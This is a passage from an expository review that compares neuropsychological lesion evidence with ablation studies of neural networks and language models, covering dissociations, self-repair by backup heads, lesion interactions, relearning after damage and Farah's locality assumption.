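The intact models averaged between 81 and 85 per cent in every domain, so unequal difficulty is an unlikely explanation. The effects also crossed over, since damaging language neurons mainly harmed language and damaging formal-reasoning neurons mainly harmed formal reasoning. The controls were stricter than random neurons, because each control set consisted of neurons that matter for some other task. The pattern held in all six models, when Han and colleagues selected more or fewer neurons, and when they used mean or zero ablation.

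Averaged over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points between domains. The within-domain figure mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers it to about 19 points. The separation is still large, but the evidence for a distinct set of neurons is much weaker for social tasks than for formal reasoning.

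The choice of tasks may partly explain why the newer study disagrees with Hanna and colleagues, who found little overlap between formal tasks. Five of the newer study's eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, compared with two of the five formal tasks in the older one. Closely related tasks may well share neurons, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that different kinds of grammatical agreement do. A broader set of language tasks would show whether the shared neurons handle language in general or mostly grammatical number. The newer study also used much larger models, which may be another reason for the disagreement.

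The method of choosing neurons also helps explain why losing "language neurons" hardly affected reasoning, while losing AlKhamissi and colleagues' "language units" left models unable to follow their input. Suppose a neuron helps the model recognise words and is equally active for "these" and "this". Its two activities cancel in the formula, so it gets an importance of zero, however important it is to the model's performance. The formula finds neurons that carry information that differs between the two problems, such as whether a noun should be plural, and a model can lose that information and still add numbers.

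Another possible explanation is that the neurons respond to subject matter rather than kinds of reasoning, since the physical tasks mention materials and the social ones mention feelings. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They also report that the similarity of the prompts doesn't fully account for the overlap. But GPT-2 probably also represents word meanings less well, so it is an imperfect comparison. One could instead describe a dancer on a narrow beam and ask either whether she will fall or how she feels. If the neurons identified with the physical tasks mattered only for the first question, subject matter would be a much less likely explanation.

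### Removing memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of a model's weights instead of units. Curvature measures how sharply the model's error rises when its weights change in a given direction. Directions the model uses for many texts have high curvature on average. A direction that matters only for one memorised passage has low average curvature, because changing the weights along it doesn't affect the model's error on most texts.

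The researchers split each weight matrix W into components of size

Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

where vⱼ is a pattern in the layer's input and uᵢ is a pattern in the error signals at its output. They estimated a component's curvature by multiplying the strengths of the two patterns, averaged over many texts. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, they then kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total, and removed the rest.

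| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one mathematics problem, the edited model gave the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220.

The shares in the table aren't directly comparable. In the main recitation test, the model has to produce 48 tokens without a mistake. If damage left each token with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the model would still recite only about 8.5 per cent of passages correctly. Guessing raises the scores on tests with a few fixed answers. A model that falls from 60 to 57 per cent on true-or-false questions keeps 95 per cent of its score but only 70 per cent of its margin above chance. Some of the gap between logic and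 recitation therefore comes from the scoring, though probably not all of it, since the model also recited few passages even approximately.

The result is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would require another edit that damages logic and spares recitation. Removing the high-curvature components is unlikely to do this, because nearly every text depends on them. Removing the weakest components of one layer, without using curvature, also suppressed recitation, reducing exact recitation to 3.0 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for the curvature method. Suppressing recitation therefore doesn't show that memorised text depends on one particular set of components.

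Facts that appear often in training also survived much better than rare ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on some of the most common kinds hardly changed. Frequent words likewise resisted damage in Bullinaria's networks, which had no separate store for rare words. Merullo and colleagues describe their results as a spectrum, which fits the evidence better than two separate systems for recall and reasoning. They acknowledge that arithmetic may depend on precise, specialised mechanisms instead of memorised answers.

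### What "separate" can mean

The table applies the four checks to the main claims.

| Claim | Similar difficulty | Several severities | Crossover | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language units, AlKhamissi and colleagues | No second ability tested | Yes, for language | Not tested | Ten models |
| Reasoning and social units, Jamaa and colleagues | Not matched | No | No; mathematics units did more harm to theory of mind | Inconsistent |
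| Reading units, Honarmand and colleagues | Not matched, but random damage harmed both | Yes | Yes, against random damage | Two more models |
| Formal and functional circuits, Hanna and colleagues | Models did well on all tasks | One target for performance | Weak | Averages over five models |
| Four domains, Han and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Six models |
| Recall and reasoning, Merullo and colleagues | No | One setting for most tasks | Not tested | Recitation only |

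Only the claim about four domains passes all the checks. It supports a fairly modest separation, in which a researcher can disrupt one group of tasks through a small set of neurons and leave other groups nearly unaffected. The neurons for different domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, so they don't form separate regions. They also depend on many shared components. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit for every task they studied included every feed-forward layer, and that the connections shared by all the circuits were mostly between feed-forward layers. Without these shared connections, each circuit was half its original size or less.

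Han and colleagues' result is good evidence that different kinds of task depend on different neurons, despite Shallice's objection to elaborately chosen lesions. They picked out one neuron in a thousand across the whole model, which no stroke could do, but they chose the neurons for their importance to one task without checking whether other domains would survive. The selection therefore did not guarantee that reasoning would survive the loss of language neurons. Ordinary damage to the model would still rarely reveal that different tasks depend on different neurons.

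## What follows when removing a part changes nothing?

A dissociation depends as much on the task that survives the damage as on the one that fails. An ablation that impairs grammar but spares arithmetic doesn't show that the ablated part contributes nothing to arithmetic. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damage to any single layer caused no detectable symptoms of aphasia, even though the layers together clearly contribute to language.

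An ablation can leave a score unchanged for at least four reasons:

- The model doesn't use the part for this task.
- The part has a duplicate, which carries on working.
- A different part can do the same job.
- The test is too easy, or measures the wrong thing, and misses a real loss.

A poor test is the easiest of these to rule out, because one can add harder or different tests. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) studied DETR, a transformer that finds the objects in a photograph, draws a box around each one and labels it. The researchers set random shares of the weights in its attention layers to zero, with 100 random selections at each level of damage. One group of layers brings information from the picture into the final stage of processing. Zeroing half the weights there lowered the score for placing boxes by 26 points, from about 70, while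 the score for labels held steady until this level of damage, the highest tested. A researcher who zeroed 30 per cent of the weights and checked only the labels would have concluded that the layers did nothing. The labelling score also leaves out boxes that match no real object, so it can miss some failures.

In another group of attention layers, zeroing half the weights hardly changed either score. Hütten and colleagues suggest that the trained model no longer needs these layers because other connections already supply the information. That would explain the result, but it doesn't show whether the layers would supply the information if those other connections failed.

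### Duplicates and substitutes

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman distinguished two ways a biological system can survive the loss of a part. Redundancy means that identical parts perform the same function, and degeneracy means that structurally different parts can perform it. A building with two identical lifts is redundant, while a building with a lift and a staircase is degenerate. If one lift breaks down, people in either building can still reach the top floor, but in a power cut only those with a staircase can. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* uses the same definitions, but *Algorithmic Perspectives of Network Transitive Reduction Problems* notes that some biologists also speak of redundancy when related genes back one another up.

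*Degeneracy* describes degenerate parts as both functionally redundant and functionally independent, meaning that they can replace each other on one task while doing different work on others. Testing enough tasks should therefore distinguish them from exact duplicates, because removing a duplicated part should affect none of the tasks, while removing a degenerate part should impair at least one. Two attention heads in a trained language model practically never have the same weights, so the question is nearly always whether they are degenerate.

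According to the same review, Tononi and colleagues also found that their simulated networks became more complex as degeneracy increased. They used "complexity" to mean a combination of specialised parts and close cooperation among them. Complexity was low both when the neurons fired independently and when they all fired together. If the relationship holds more widely, null results should be especially common in complex systems, which are the ones researchers most want to understand.

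Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out in 2002 that if either of two brain systems is enough for a task, a patient who loses one of them still performs normally. A researcher who studies only patients who have lost one system will find no deficit on that task, and so will miss both systems. Finding them requires patients who have lost both, or brain scans showing which regions a patient uses after losing one.

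People may still be able to read regular words after losing part of the reading system. On the two-route theory, either route can pronounce MINT, so testing the dyslexic patients KT and WB only on regular words would have given little sign that each had lost a different route. The evidence came from irregular words like PINT, which only one route can pronounce, and made-up words like SLINT, which need the other.

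### How a language model makes up for a missing head

The best-studied example in a language model comes from GPT-2 small. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues gave it sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They found that three of the model's 144 attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three, the model still usually produced the right name, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, did more of the copying.

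Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John" by 2.57 on average, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable. Removing the three name movers reduces the margin only to 2.29, which still makes "Mary" about 10 times as probable. The direct contribution of eight backup heads roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would hardly detect the loss of the three heads that normally do most of the copying.

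McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters, and named it after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so they could calculate how much each layer contributes directly to the score of the model's preferred answer, and compare this with how far the score fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. It should have fallen by at least that much, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

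After an ablation, another attention layer later in the model contributed more than usual, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. For ablations around the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. But the 7-billion-parameter model has backups despite being trained without dropout, so something else must be able to produce them.

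Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on a special task. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's score after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

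Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and uneven. It could restore most of a head's contribution on one token and almost none on another, and on some tokens the ablation even improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda find the incompleteness mildly reassuring, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they will usually look important even when greatly underestimated. Heads of middling importance are more likely to be misjudged.

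Part of the repair turned out to be simple arithmetic. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually reduces this size, from S to S′, so everything else in the stream counts for slightly more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head rescales the rest by S/S′ = 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Without rescaling it would have fallen by 0.5, so rescaling makes up more than half of the loss, although no other part has taken over any of the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, but warn that the figure is rough.

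Feed-forward neurons that lower the answer's score explain some of the rest. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. Often a handful of neurons account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's lost contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons involved change from text to text. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small similarly lower the score of a name that the model is already about to repeat. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to these two heads.

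Rushing and Nanda speculate that models have backup heads because each layer improves on a draft of the answer by adding what earlier layers left out. If no earlier head has copied the name, a later head that can copy names will do it. This idea is supported by the fact that the backup heads copy names in other texts even when the model is intact. They also start copying in the Mary-and-John task when experimenters give them the input that the name movers normally receive. Because the backups also do other work, they are degenerate rather than redundant. However, some heads that perform more basic operations, such as continuing a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups, which counts against the idea.

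### Backups or brakes?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that parts described as "backup" or "repair" do the same thing before and after damage, though those words suggest a reaction to it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

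Every statement had a partner with the opposite truth value, which differed from it in a single detail. The researchers could therefore set a neuron anywhere between its activity on the statement (λ = 1) and its activity on the partner (λ = −1). At each setting they measured how much a later part of the model contributed to the right verdict. The contribution E followed a straight line quite closely:

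E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that switched on only after damage would contribute the same amount until the signal became weak, then suddenly contribute more. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to three settings and used them to predict two others. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of those 68, the paper calls the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because they contributed more as the neuron's signal weakened.

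Suppose a counterweight has an own value of −0.5 and a slope of −1. It lowers the margin for the right verdict by 1.5 when the neuron is at its normal setting, but by only 0.5 halfway to the partner's setting, where λ is 0. The ablation has reduced the counterweight's harm by 1 point, which would look the same as recruiting a helper worth 1 point. This adds a fifth explanation for a null result. Even if no other part can do the ablated part's job, the score may hold up because the ablation has also weakened a part that was lowering the margin.

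Ahmad and colleagues present this as the single explanation of self-repair, which goes further than their evidence. They tested one kind of question and chose the later parts because these promote or suppress words about truth. They had only five settings in the normal range, so a slight curve could look like a straight line. In the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all of them counterweights, but the other three need another explanation.

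The findings on backup heads partly fit the idea. Gong and colleagues report that the backups contribute gradually more as one, two or three name movers are removed, as expected if the connection is permanent. But by their measure, the eight backups were already helping by 0.57 before any ablation, so release from inhibition can't be the full explanation.

Self-repair also depends on training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), further training on the Mary-and-John task steadily increased one name mover's self-repair until the pattern changed abruptly. The paper suggests that the extra training may create more backup heads, but this is still a guess.

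### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

If different parts of a network can do the same job, someone looking for the circuit behind a behaviour might find any one of several circuits. Schizophrenia research has a similar problem, because several faults can produce the same symptoms, but in this case the different explanations may all be true of the same network.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit in it. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested each circuit by deleting everything outside it, and 85 circuits still performed perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a series of logical steps, and found an average of about 536 that fitted its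 activity. The number of explanations rose steeply in larger networks and fell when a network had to learn several functions at once.

The count of 85 probably overstates the variety, because adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Still, no network in Méloux and colleagues' main experiments had just one circuit with one description. They point out that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since any that works will do. It matters a great deal for working out what a particular part is for.

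Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, so that after A B C D and later A B C, the right answer is D. The researchers varied only how common the words were. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with the same kind of word. A circuit extracted with one kind of word also generally worked on the others, so the different connections don't show that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

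Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to degeneracy in biology. Their results also allow a simpler interpretation, that the circuits mostly contain the same mechanism plus assorted connections that add very little. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

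Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis while keeping the model and task the same. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, Mahale combined published options for extracting and judging circuits in thousands of ways, 7,561 of which produced a usable result. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers, and the second most common was that it depends mainly on late ones. The circuits' behaviour also agreed barely more than chance would predict, so they weren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

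Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the results were circuits with 10 connections, while others had up to 10,000. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 5,000, the two share only 0.2 per cent of their connections by this measure, even though they don't contradict each other. Among circuits of equal size, conclusions about which layers matter most still differed in 27 per cent of pairs.

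The two studies are compatible. Two circuits are alternative explanations of a behaviour only if both reproduce it to the same standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by running their circuits on every kind of word, whereas Mahale varied the standard, among other things. Finding two different circuits is therefore weak evidence of degeneracy until someone has shown that each can do what the other does.

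### Relearning after damage

Self-repair and relearning can both hide how important a removed part was. Self-repair happens within a single computation without changing the weights, while relearning changes the weights through further training. A patient who reads normally a year after a stroke may have depended heavily on the damaged region beforehand.

In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (1992, expanded in a 1996 article), Plaut damaged a version of Hinton and Shallice's reading network with two kinds of lesion, each of which reduced accuracy on the 40 words to around 20 per cent. Plaut then retrained the network on 20 of the words and kept testing it on the other 20.

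After damage to the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network got over 90 per cent of the practised words right within 20 rounds of retraining. Accuracy on words left out of retraining also rose, from 20 to 68 per cent. After damage to the connections from the letters, the practised words took more than 40 rounds to reach 90 per cent, and the unpractised ones didn't improve.

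The difference comes from what the damaged connections do. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a change that helps the network settle on "dog" will probably help it settle on "cat". The connections from the letters, however, have to turn similar spellings into unrelated meanings, so relearning one word does not help with another. Plaut proposed using the spread of improvement to unpractised words to estimate where a patient's damage lies.

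At least one patient recovered as the clean-up lesion predicts. EE, a postal worker with a head injury, had trouble with a set of words and practised half of them using cards with picture clues to their meanings. His accuracy rose from 44 to 100 per cent on the practised words and from 44 to 85 per cent on the rest. His scores had been stable before the therapy, so ordinary healing is an unlikely explanation. Other patients have improved only on the words they practised.

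Language models can recover abilities too. Michelle Lo and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that lost neurons associated with a concept quickly regained their performance, and that other neurons came to represent the concept. Recovery isn't always complete. Retraining OLMoE on everyday dialogues restored less than half of the grammar accuracy it had lost.

Fast recovery might mean that the knowledge had largely survived in the remaining weights, or only that the model is good at learning. Testing on unpractised items, as Plaut did with words, could distinguish the two. A researcher could ablate a model until it fails on a large set of facts, retrain it on half of them and test it on the other half. If the facts are unrelated, the model can't learn the second half from the first, so any improvement on the second half must come from knowledge that survived. This matters when removing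 dangerous knowledge, because a model could fail every question straight after the ablation while most of the knowledge remained.

### Removing several parts at once

When one part can cover for another, the obvious next step is to remove both. Sitton, Mozer and Farah showed in 2000 how much damaging parts in combination can matter. They modelled optic aphasia, in which people can't name objects they see, although they can show how to use them and can name them by touch. This is puzzling because patients seem able to get from sight to meaning and from meaning to names, but can't do one after the other.

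Both of the network's pathways were mildly damaged. Each could still correct small errors, so the network did fairly well on tasks that used only one. Naming a seen object used both, and the combined errors were too large to correct. The damage was superadditive, meaning that the two lesions together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects, so either lesion alone might have looked harmless.

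Two simple cases show what single lesions miss. Let v be a network's performance when only the listed parts work, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for perfect performance. If either part A or part B is enough for the task, then v(A), v(B) and v(AB) are all 1, and performance falls to 0 only when both are gone. If the task needs both parts, v(AB) is 1 and the other values are 0. The interaction between the parts is

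I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

which gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either part is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when the task needs both.

Another way to summarise the results is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. It is the average amount that a part adds to performance when one puts the parts back in every possible order. With two parts, the value of A is

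φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)]

Suppose two parts, A and B, are added one at a time. If either part is enough for the task, A adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. If the task needs both parts, A adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. A's average contribution over the two orders is one half in both cases.

| | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
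|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task uses neither part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Each part does half the work | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| The task needs both parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |

Single lesions can't distinguish two interchangeable parts from two unused ones. Shapley values can, but they are the same whether the parts replace each other, share the work or depend on each other. The interaction separates those three arrangements. (Superadditive damage corresponds to a negative interaction here, because v measures performance rather than loss.)

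Keinan and colleagues introduced Shapley values to lesion analysis in 2004, and in 2022 Fakhar and Hilgetag applied them to a small network that played an arcade game. The values are useful for ranking parts because a part with a perfect substitute still gets some credit. A researcher who wants to know how the parts work together also has to report their interactions.

Testing every combination of lesions is impractical in a large network, because a network with n parts has 2ⁿ possible sets of lesions. Twelve parts give 4,096 sets, which is manageable, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small give about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only pairs of heads would take 10,296 ablations, but would miss cases where three heads can replace one another, because removing any two of them still changes nothing. Shapley values are easier to estimate than to calculate exactly, because one can average each part's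 effect over a random sample of the orders in which parts are removed.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 combinations of 12 selected neurons in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The questions took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activity they have when the question is only who the main character is. This usually changed the model's preferred answer from that of the second step to that of the first, such as from Scar to Simba. Often a few of the neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where all 12 together changed the answer, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

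This result is closer to the case in which the task needs both parts than to degeneracy, because if one group could cover for the other, disturbing a single group would have changed nothing. Such pairs of groups were also more common when the model's original preference was fairly weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13). A weak preference takes little to overturn, so more groups can do it. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

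Gong and colleagues found a way to look for backups that requires fewer ablations. They start with a set of parts already known to be important, such as the three name movers. They then ablate each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers missing, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the name movers are missing. This takes fewer than 300 ablations, yet the change in a head's effect includes its interactions of every order with the missing set. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an unused part in any measurement of single parts in the intact model.

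When they ranked the heads in this way, a known backup came above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure was only 40 per cent when they removed other sets of three heads that did about as much damage, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs to stop them compensating, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect of parts that compensate for one another.

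The method works less well elsewhere. In twelve tests involving four kinds of head, its scores correlated with directly measured repair in the right direction eleven times, but the average correlation was only 0.12. It also needs a known set to start from. Name movers are easy to find because they write the name straight to the output, so researchers can see their contribution without removing anything. If two parts earlier in the model compensate for each other's removal, neither may have such a visible effect, and the only way to find them may be to remove many combinations of parts.

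## What follows when removing a part causes a failure?

If removing a part causes a failure, it doesn't follow that the part's job was to prevent it. The psychologist Richard Gregory warned against this inference in one of his earliest papers, with an example he repeated in an interview for Web of Stories. A radio may howl when someone takes out a component, but the component was not a howl suppressor. Removing it produces a different system, in which the remaining parts work differently because their surroundings have changed.

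An amplifier howls when too much of its output leaks back into its input. Suppose it multiplies every signal by 100. If 0.5 per cent of the output leaks back, a stray signal halves each time round and dies away. If 2 per cent leaks back, the signal doubles each time and grows into a howl. A component that steadies the supply voltage can also keep this leak small, so removing it from a radio may make the undamaged amplifier howl.

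A researcher who has abolished an ability by removing a part might claim any of three things about that part:

- Necessity: the system as it stands can't do the task without it.
- Specificity: losing it harms this task much more than others.
- Computation: it carries out the step that is now missing.

A failure after damage is direct evidence only that the damaged part is necessary for the failed task. Testing other tasks can establish that the part is specific to that task. If a radio with a built-in cassette player loses its power cable, it can neither receive stations nor play tapes, so the cable is necessary for reception but not specific to it. Without its aerial, the radio still plays tapes, so the aerial is both necessary for reception and specific to it. But even a perfect double dissociation leaves open what a part computes, and the aerial doesn't pick out a station or turn the signal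 into sound.

### When undamaged parts stop working normally

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that neuropsychologists generally rely on a "locality" assumption that the undamaged parts of the mind keep working as before. This assumption is close to Caramazza's premise that a patient's mind is the normal mind with a local change. Farah traced it to the view that the mind consists of modules in Fodor's sense, closed to most outside information. If the parts instead constantly influence one another, losing one should change what the others do.

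One of Farah's three examples concerns attention. Patients with damage to the parietal lobe on one side of the brain respond fairly quickly to a target on the side opposite the damage if a cue has already drawn their attention there, but very slowly if the cue has drawn it to their good side. They seem to have lost a mechanism for disengaging attention, and psychologists had proposed such a mechanism.

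Jonathan Cohen, Richard Romero and Farah produced the same pattern in a network that has no such mechanism. One group of units attends to the left and another to the right, and each inhibits the other. After a lesion weakens one group, it can still respond to a target when the other group is inactive, but it takes much longer when a cue has already activated the other group. Because the delay comes from the undamaged group, the supposed disengaging mechanism is like Gregory's howl suppressor.

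### Losing animals without a store for animals

Farah's best-known example is the loss of knowledge about living things. After a brain infection, the patient JBR could identify 90 per cent of pictures of nonliving things but only 6 per cent of pictures of living ones. He defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but all he could say of an ostrich was "unusual". After a stroke, another patient, VER, showed the opposite pattern. When asked to point to the picture that matched a spoken word, VER was right for 86 per cent of animals and 96 per cent of flowers, but only 63 per cent of objects. The obvious inference is that the brain stores knowledge of living and nonliving things separately.

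Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues suggested another explanation, that people know living things mainly by how they look and nonliving things mainly by what they are for. Damage to visual knowledge would then mostly affect living things. This could also explain why patients who had lost knowledge of living things did badly on gemstones and fabrics, and why a patient who had lost knowledge of most objects still knew about bridges and windmills. But a patient who had lost only visual knowledge should still know what animals do, and several patients didn't. One could identify only 58 per cent of animals from descriptions that left out their appearance, such as a farm animal that bellows and gives milk.

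Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, tested whether a network organised by kind of feature could produce all these deficits. To find out how many features of each kind to use, they gave 42 students dictionary definitions. Half underlined words about a thing's appearance, and the other half underlined words about what it does or is for.

| | Visual descriptions per definition | Functional descriptions per definition | Ratio |
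|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 2.68 | 0.35 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Nonliving things | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.4 to 1 |

The definitions confirmed only half of the suggestion, since visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones for nonliving things too.

The network had 24 units for a thing's name, 24 for its picture and 80 for its meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 were visual and 20 functional, to match the overall ratio of about three to one. Random patterns over these units represented ten living and ten nonliving things. On average, the pattern for a living thing included 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and the pattern for a nonliving thing included 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. Connections ran in both directions within and between the groups, but none linked name units directly to picture units. The network learned to produce a thing's name and meaning from its picture, and its picture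 and meaning from its name.

Farah and McClelland then destroyed some of the visual or functional units and tested the network on matching names and pictures. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19.

| Share of units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: nonliving | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: nonliving |
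|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

Guessing among 20 things would give 5 per cent, so without its visual units the network did no better than chance on living things. Four variants gave the same general pattern, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units. The results also include a true crossover. The network that had lost 40 per cent of its visual units did better on nonliving things than the one that had lost 99 per cent of its functional units (91 against 73 per cent), but worse on living things (86 against 100 per cent).

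In this network, the visual units are necessary for recognising living things, and damaging them mainly impairs recognition of living things. But they aren't a store only for living things, because the network also uses them for nonliving things.

Farah and McClelland tested locality most directly by examining the functional units, which they left intact in this experiment. They measured how well the pattern over these units matched the correct one, with 1 as the score before damage. After they removed 99 per cent of the visual units, the score fell to 0.81 for nonliving things and 0.65 for living ones. So visual damage also impaired knowledge of what living things do, as in the patients.

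This happens because the units in a pattern help keep one another active. As a rough illustration, suppose every active unit gives a functional unit equal support. When the input is a picture of an animal, that support comes from 24 picture units, about 16 visual units and one other functional unit, so losing the visual units removes 39 per cent of it. For a nonliving thing, the numbers are about 24, 9 and 6, and the loss is only 23 per cent. A neuropsychologist who assumed locality would probably conclude that the damage had also reached the functional units, or had struck a separate store for living things.

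The explanation works better for mild losses of functional knowledge than for severe ones. One patient whom Farah had studied answered questions about living things at chance, whether or not the questions concerned appearance. The network cannot answer questions, so it is hard to say whether a score of 0.65 is low enough to produce such answers. Nothing in the simulation makes the "visual" units visual, either. The patterns are random, so any two groups used in these proportions would give the same results. The evidence for calling the groups visual and functional has to come from the dictionary study and the patients.

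The same network may also explain a stranger deficit. A patient described by Rosaleen McCarthy and Warrington identified 94 per cent of living things from pictures but only 33 per cent from their spoken names. For nonliving things, the figures were 98 and 89 per cent. McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain might have separate stores for each category and also for access through words and through vision. Farah and McClelland instead cut the connections from the network's name units to its visual units. With all of these connections cut, the network made no mistakes with pictures. When given names, it got 80 per cent of nonliving things right but failed on every living thing.

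Cutting 80 per cent of these connections harmed performance on nonliving things more than cutting all of them, lowering the score to 66 per cent. The remaining connections sent misleading signals to the visual units, which interfered with the help those units normally get from the functional units. Cutting all the connections stopped the interference. A researcher who tested only the partial lesion would overestimate how much the network needs these connections for nonliving things.

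A selective loss doesn't have to come from damage in one place. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen describe a network in which either local or widespread damage can impair one category, natural things or artefacts, more than the other. This happens mainly because the features of natural things co-occur differently from those of artefacts. Widespread damage is the more realistic model of Alzheimer's disease.

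### Which assumption do these networks refute?

Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, rejected Farah's diagnosis. In parallel distributed processing, the approach behind these networks, many units work at the same time on shared patterns. Farah and McClelland's network clearly conflicts with strong modularity, because its visual and functional units exchange signals throughout the task.

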